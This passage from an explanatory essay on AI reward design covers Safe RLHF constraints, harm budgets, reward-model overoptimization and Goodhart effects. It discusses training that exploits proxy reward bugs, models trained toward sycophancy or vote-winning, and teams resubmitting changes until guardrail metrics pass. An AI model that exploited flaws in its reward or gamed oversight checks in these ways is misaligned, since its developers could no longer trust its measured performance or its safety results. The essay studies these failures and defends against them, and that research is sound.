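(Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model.) On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. If 100 of 1,000 answers were unsafe, it would catch 55 and also flag about 7 safe ones. The other 45 unsafe answers would be scored on helpfulness alone unless Meta had tagged their prompts.

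The switch also creates a jump in the reward. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, but one with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.90 gets a reward of 0.90. A small error in the safety score can therefore cause a large error in the reward.

### Limits with a moving weight

Instead of pricing harm, the company could choose the most helpful policy with at most 1% harmful answers, which is the balanced one. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained language models with a limit of this kind. One model scored how helpful each answer was, and another, the cost model, scored how harmful it was. Training aimed to

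maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The researchers first wrote the limit as a rule for every answer, then relaxed it to apply to the average because the stricter version was hard to train. Very safe answers can then offset dangerous ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero.

To enforce the limit, the software uses a multiplier, λ, and trains the model to raise

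helpfulness − λ × (cost − limit)

The method raises λ, the weight on cost, when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. At any moment, the training objective is a weighted sum of helpfulness and cost, with cost counted as a penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, divides the sum by 1 + λ, so helpfulness and cost have equal weights when λ is 1, and weights of 20% and 80% when λ is 4.

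In the four-policy example, training with a small λ favours the bold policy, which breaks the 1% limit. The software raises λ above 10, and training then favours the balanced policy. Harm is now below the limit, so λ falls until training favours the bold policy again. If training favours the bold policy a third of the time and the balanced one the rest, harm averages exactly 1%. But the company releases only one model, which could be the bold one. Real models change gradually, so the swings should be smaller.

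A weight that changes during training can still work better than a fixed one, since the right weight may change as a model becomes safer. Dai and colleagues compared their multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that human labellers considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The later rounds also added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

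A multiplier doesn't protect goals outside its limit: correctness still collapsed when Li and colleagues let the software adjust the brevity weight.

#### Successors to Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the multiplier guarantees safety only on average over training. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, that model scored a reply recommending a locksmith at 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Their own cost model scored it at 0.05, but has a different bias because they labelled any content that could help a criminal as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

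They replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

average helpfulness − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

In the four-policy example, any λ above 15 selects the balanced policy, and the chatbot gains nothing by becoming more cautious than the limit requires. Pandit and colleagues state that the excess over the limit will be at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible size of the helpfulness reward. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and the permitted excess is 0.01, λ must be at least 100. If the reward can also be as low as −R, the proof requires λ to be twice as large. In practice they chose a moderate λ without using R, so the guarantee doesn't automatically cover their trained models, and the limit still applies only to an average.

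*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit, to account for errors in estimating the average. RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, which makes it harder for very safe answers to offset dangerous ones. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer. All these methods still need a good measure of harm.

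### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, safety comes first and the other measures only break ties. Policy A beats policy B if

harm(A) < harm(B), or harm(A) = harm(B) and helpfulness(A) > helpfulness(B)

In the example, the chatbot refuses everything, because refusing causes 0% harm and the cautious policy causes 0.1%. The cautious policy's helpfulness score of 0.60 has no effect on the choice. A car under the same rule would stay parked, since every trip carries some risk.

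Strict priority works better when many options tie on safety. A company could create ties by treating all harm rates below 1% as equal, but it would then choose the balanced policy, just as it would with an ordinary limit.

A large enough weight w on harm can have the same effect as strict priority. If the company measures helpfulness from 0 to 1 and harm to the nearest 0.1 percentage point, any w above 1,000 gives the same ranking as strict priority, because the smallest difference in harm then outweighs the largest possible difference in helpfulness.

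### Harm budgets

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose pricing some harms and limiting others. Their formula for the value of a deployed language model system is

U − λ × (running costs + retries + human review + Σ pₖLₖ)

where U is the value of the correct answers, pₖ is the chance of failure k, Lₖ is the damage it does, and λ converts costs into the units of U. The sum includes only failures with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund. Severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error or a leak of sensitive data, each have a budget instead:

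pₖ ≤ εₖ

A system that exceeds a budget is excluded, whatever its value. In OrcaRouter's formula, by contrast, a better answer can offset a failure penalty.

Abbas and colleagues subtract costs instead of dividing by them, because a ratio favours systems that do very little very cheaply. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1. A system that gets 20% of requests right at 1 cent per request has a value-to-cost ratio of 20, while one that gets 90% right at 10 cents per request has a ratio of 9. After subtracting costs, the first system is worth 19 cents per request and the second is worth 80 cents.

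Abbas and colleagues also argue that a company shouldn't set the budgets and damage estimates alone, because it benefits from loose budgets and low estimates, and that it should at least publish its reasons. They want Lₖ to include damage to users and third parties. They also want each severe-harm budget to hold for every affected group, since an average can hide a high failure rate in one group.

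These are sensible requirements, but the paper is conceptual and contains no experiment. A budget is useful only if someone can measure the harm rate. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 answers, a company would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no cases. For one in a million, it would need to check about three million, and it would need that many for each group it checked separately.

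The checks also have to be accurate. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate of harm will be about 100 times the true rate. A detector that misses half of all harmful answers will make a system look twice as safe as it is.

### Does every limit imply a price?

An economist might reply that a limit still implies a price. By setting a 1% limit, the company in the example gives up the bold policy's extra 0.15 of helpfulness to avoid 1.5 percentage points of harm, so it values avoiding one harmful answer at least as much as ten fully helpful ones. It also rejects the cautious policy, which would give up 37.5 fully helpful answers for each further harmful one avoided. The limit leads to the same choice as any price between 10 and 37.5.

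Governments already state such prices. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, and this figure is used to compare the cost of a safety measure with a small reduction in the risk of death. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every effect of driving in money. If a trip is worth $25 and death is the only risk, driving and staying parked have equal value when the risk is one death in 464,000 trips.

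A company that doesn't know what its safety limits cost may spend money on them that could save more lives elsewhere. Suppose one limit forces it to spend $1 million for each injury prevented, while a change to another of its products could prevent an injury for $10,000. Moving the money to the second product would prevent a hundred times as many injuries.

A limit doesn't always imply a price, however. If the balanced policy's helpfulness were 0.65, the 1% limit would still select it, but no price would. Unless the company could mix policies, the balanced policy would lie in the kind of dent that weighted sums can't reach.

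Prices and limits also behave differently when circumstances change. At a price of 12, the balanced policy scores 0.69 and the bold one 0.66. If an update raises the bold policy's helpfulness from 0.90 to 0.95, its score rises to 0.71, so the company switches policies and its harm rate quadruples from 0.5% to 2%. A 1% limit would keep the balanced policy in place. When riskier policies become more helpful, a fixed price can let harm rise, while a fixed limit raises the implied price instead.

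Abbas and colleagues also argue, on moral grounds, that being able to put a number on a harm doesn't make that price defensible, especially if the people who suffer the harm never accepted the risk. A price also can't show who benefits and who gets hurt.

Whoever sets a safety limit should calculate and publish the price it implies, but that doesn't mean a system should optimise against that price. If the price is too low, the system can keep increasing its reward by causing more harm, whereas a limit caps measurable harm. A company can use the price to decide where to set the limit, then train and test its system against the limit.

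## Weaker optimisation and checks outside the reward

A limit on harm covers only the harms that somebody measures, and a reward with better terms and weights is still a proxy. Developers can also keep the same reward but restrict how far the system optimises it, or track measures outside the reward and cancel a change if those get worse.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

Researchers need to check the true reward thousands of times to see when a proxy stops working, and human judgements are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

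One way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n moves the output further from what the model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues measured this by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models behave identically and grows as one favours answers that the other rarely gives. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

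R = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the proxy starts to mislead. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | Divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
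| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

Here, picking from 60,000 answers takes 600 times as much computation as picking from 100 and gives a slightly worse result. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

The formula R = d(α − β ln d) fitted the results for reinforcement learning. Larger proxy models and more data weakened the decline. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Penalising divergence during training had much the same effect as stopping sooner, although the researchers warn this finding may depend on their settings.

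*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in true reward and may have made it worse. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers trained against them.

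How far to push a proxy should depend on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. They recommend a divergence of about ln(pM). By that rule, doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more divergence, which in best-of-n means roughly doubling n.

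Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and a number of comparisons, M, between 600 and 300,000. The best true gain rose in line with √(ln M), which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy model, ln M fitted about equally well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, so they don't show whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

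### When a few errors are huge

Some proxies fail much more abruptly than Gao and colleagues' curves suggest. In this invented example, a company has 10,000 answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It keeps those with the highest proxy scores. The table gives the average true quality of the answers it keeps under three kinds of error:

| Answers kept | Every score has a bell-curve error of the same spread | A bug adds 100 points to 10 random answers | A bug adds 100 points to 10 answers of quality −2 |
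|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1,000 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.72 |
| Top 100 | 1.88 | 2.43 | 2.23 |
| Top 10 | 2.38 | 0 | −2 |

With bell-curve errors, stricter selection always helps, even though half of each high score is luck. With either bug, the score is exact for 9,990 answers, and the ten it gets wrong rank highest. The company therefore does better than with the noisy score until it keeps only those ten. A trial that kept the top 100 would favour the proxies that fail worst under stronger selection.

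Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat this mathematically. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and look at the average of G when M exceeds a rising threshold m. If G and ξ follow independent bell curves with variances a and b, that average approaches

m × a / (a + b)

so selection stays useful. But among the selected cases, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. A team that checked the correlation only among its top-scoring items might wrongly abandon a proxy that was still working.

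The outcome depends partly on how quickly extreme values become rare in each of the two distributions. They become rare quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality. If those errors are also independent of a light-tailed goal, selection eventually becomes useless, as in the table's middle column of errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect weak Goodhart when the goal never rises above some level short of its maximum, and strong Goodhart when selection drives the goal to its minimum.

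In their example of the strong kind, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when quality is low. The average goal then falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now describes the error's tail and a larger b means a lighter one. With the error's scale set to 1 and a threshold of 100, the average goal drops from 1 to about 0.0001 if b is 3, and to about 0.000001 if b is 4. The lighter tail causes the larger drop here, so the loss depends on how errors relate to quality as well as on the weight of the tail.

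In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance because they can't write down the true goal and so can't know how the error behaves. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The uncertainty is real, but it isn't evidence for the worst case, and the mathematical results cover only particular distributions.

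A simple precaution is to cap the score. If the company in the example capped scores at 3, about 13 good answers would tie with the 10 that the bug had lifted. With the random bug, choosing ten of the tied answers at random would raise the average quality from 0 to about 1.9. The extreme post scores that Facebook found in 2019 suggest that production rankings can have very heavy tails.

### A rule for stopping early

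In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop training. They first ran 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell as training optimised the proxy more strongly.

The explanation is geometric. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward rises fastest in one direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides it along that face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

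Suppose the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the true reward is certain to rise only while φ + θ is less than 90°. The developer should therefore stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × proxy gain per unit when moving straight ahead

With θ at 30°, the cutoff is half the straight-ahead gain. Training continues at a face that deflects the policy by 45°, which leaves 71% of that gain, but stops at one that deflects it by 70°, which leaves 34%.

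The rule prevented the fall in every test, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. That is a large loss when only a fifth of the tests showed a fall at all, so Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule where avoiding one is essential. The developer must also estimate θ, for instance by having experts judge some of the behaviour. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

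### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of chatbots usually subtract a penalty for divergence from the original model:

reward − β × KL divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that penalising divergence from the original model can fail completely when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. Suppose a bug gives a certain answer t points, and the original model writes that answer with probability 1/t². Training raises the probability to 10/t, which adds about 10 to the average reward whatever t is. The divergence is about (10/t) × ln(10t), or 0.09 when t is 1,000 and 0.00016 when t is a million. When t is a million, the model's behaviour changes in only one in 100,000 answers, so it is no more useful than the original, yet it gets a high reward and almost no penalty.

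The penalty works much better against light-tailed errors. If the original probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay close to 10, so exploiting the bug would incur a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

They also examined two open reward models. The larger one's scores looked light-tailed on chatbot answers but were ambiguous on random text. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since using its best result 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, at a divergence of 13. Both models were small, and a composite reward that includes raw counts of shares or minutes may have much heavier tails.

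The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues place on situations a trusted policy rarely reaches comes from a mathematical guarantee. If the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the trusted policy, and training raises the proxy by P standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

(1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

standard deviations, where χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of divergence. With r = 0.8, P = 1.8 and χ² = 4, the guaranteed gain is 0.75. If training pushes further, to P = 2.5 and χ² = 25, the formula gives −0.63, so the true reward may have fallen.

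The usual penalty compares the actions two policies choose, while this one compares how often they end up in each situation. The difference matters when small changes add up. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the trusted policy in its actions but can leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

The χ² divergence also penalises rare behaviour more heavily than the KL divergence does. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts for about 7 in KL and about 1,000 in χ². In the example with the bug, χ² stays at about 100 however large t is, so the penalty for the exploit never becomes small. But an even heavier tail would defeat this penalty too.

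Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, a chatbot, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. (In the glucose simulation they treated health as the true goal and cost as the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice.) The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
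|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trusted policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone was disastrous in every environment. In the traffic and glucose simulations, training with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, presumably because the best policies there are very different from the trusted one. These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers report each one at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who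 can't measure the true reward couldn't identify that strength.

Limiting optimisation can make even a dangerous proxy useful. In a 2026 paper on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In their setting, an agent starts from policies that use no information about its environment or the true reward, and a KL penalty limits how far it moves from them to raise a proxy. However little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true reward, some proxy within that limit beats the starting point when optimised at the right strength. This requires only that some of the starting policies can turn out better than others. Under further assumptions, an agent capable enough to maximise such a proxy fully would do worse than if it had never been trained.

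The paper gives a minimum amount of information that a proxy must carry for a fully capable agent to be safe. Suppose the safety threshold is a true reward of 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.01, and the agent can bring about any particular outcome with an average probability of at most one in a million. The minimum would then be about 2.3 million bits. A human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, so developers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible.

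Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be vastly larger, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes. The paper contains no experiments, and its theorem allows an agent to generalise only within groups of outcomes that share the same reward. The paper also doesn't specify how strongly a developer should optimise.

### Choosing guardrail measures and rules

All these methods require some knowledge of the true goal. Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had a gold model. A company doesn't have one, so it relies on guardrail measures. It monitors these without optimising them, and can block a change that makes them worse.

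A useful guardrail measures something the reward could plausibly damage and doesn't share the reward's weaknesses. For the invented support assistant, the company could track how many customers contact it again about the same problem within a week, and have staff grade a random sample of conversations. Another count of minutes would add little, just as OpenAI learned little from user votes about a model it had trained to win votes.

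The company should decide what will block a launch before it sees the trial results. Suppose 0.1% of sessions are flagged as unsafe under Policy A and 0.4% under Policy B, and the company tests each policy in 1,000 sessions. It would expect one flagged session under A and four under B, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the rule "block B if it is significantly worse", B would probably launch because the trial was too small.

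A better rule puts the burden of proof on the change, so the company launches B only if it can rule out an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 sessions per policy, the margin of error is about 0.28 points, so B would usually fail this test even if the two policies were identical. The company would need well over 8,000 sessions per policy, so the rule forces it to run a large enough trial.

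The rule should also fix when the company will look at the data. If a team tests a harmless change five times as data accumulates, using a 5% significance level each time, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. If there are too many false alarms, people learn to ignore the guardrail.

Checks can also conflict. Before OpenAI's August 2026 launch, the new model did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm but not in trials with real users. How reassuring the trials were depends on their size. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 concerns self-harm, and the share of these that go badly rises from 1% to 3%. In a trial of 100,000 conversations with each model, about 50 would concern self-harm, and on average 0.5 of these would go badly with the old model and 1.5 with the new. Detecting the rise with 80% probability would take about 1.5 million conversations with each model.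 A rule written beforehand could have specified how much evidence from real users would outweigh a bad result in simulation.

### Holding users out for months

Some harms take longer to appear than a normal trial lasts. To catch them, a company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for months after everyone else has switched. YouTube's experiments with its learned ranking function, by comparison, lasted about a week.

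Suppose a change makes sessions 1% longer but causes an extra 0.2% of the remaining customers to leave each month. Total session time is higher at first, falls below that of the old version after about five months, and is 1.4% lower after a year. The company has ten million customers and holds out 100,000 of them:

| Time since the change | Customers remaining, old version | Customers remaining, new version | Margin of error |
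|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90.0% | 89.8% | ±0.2 points |
| 12 months | 60.0% | 58.6% | ±0.3 points |

The difference is within the margin of error after a month and unmistakable after a year, but by then the company may have built a dozen other changes on top of this one. A holdout also means maintaining the old version and denying some users real improvements, so companies have reason to end it early.

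### How guardrails wear out

A guardrail works because nobody optimises it, but a team can start optimising it without intending to cheat. If a harmful change has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a team that submits ten slightly different versions, each tested on new users, has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Repeated submissions select for lucky results even when each one looks like ordinary product development.

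Teams also learn what changes the measure. If complaints can block a launch, a redesign that makes the complaint button harder to find will pass more easily. A company may also add a successful guardrail to the reward, as OpenAI did with its sycophancy score, and the guardrail is then no longer an independent check. Similarly, in their chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the reward model that stood in for the truth, because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

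A company can slow this down by limiting resubmissions, keeping some measures secret from the teams it evaluates, and regularly comparing each guardrail with new human reviews. But secrecy makes a failed change harder to fix, because the team may not know why it failed.

Even a fresh guardrail can miss harm that reaches people in both groups. If a new feed formula leads publishers to write angrier posts, users in the holdout see those posts too, so the comparison understates the damage. It also leaves out people who don't use the product. Someone falsely accused in a viral post may never appear in the platform's retention figures or answer its surveys. A company could look for such effects by launching a change in only some regions and comparing outcomes for all residents. But with a few dozen regions to compare instead of millions of users, it would detect only large effects.
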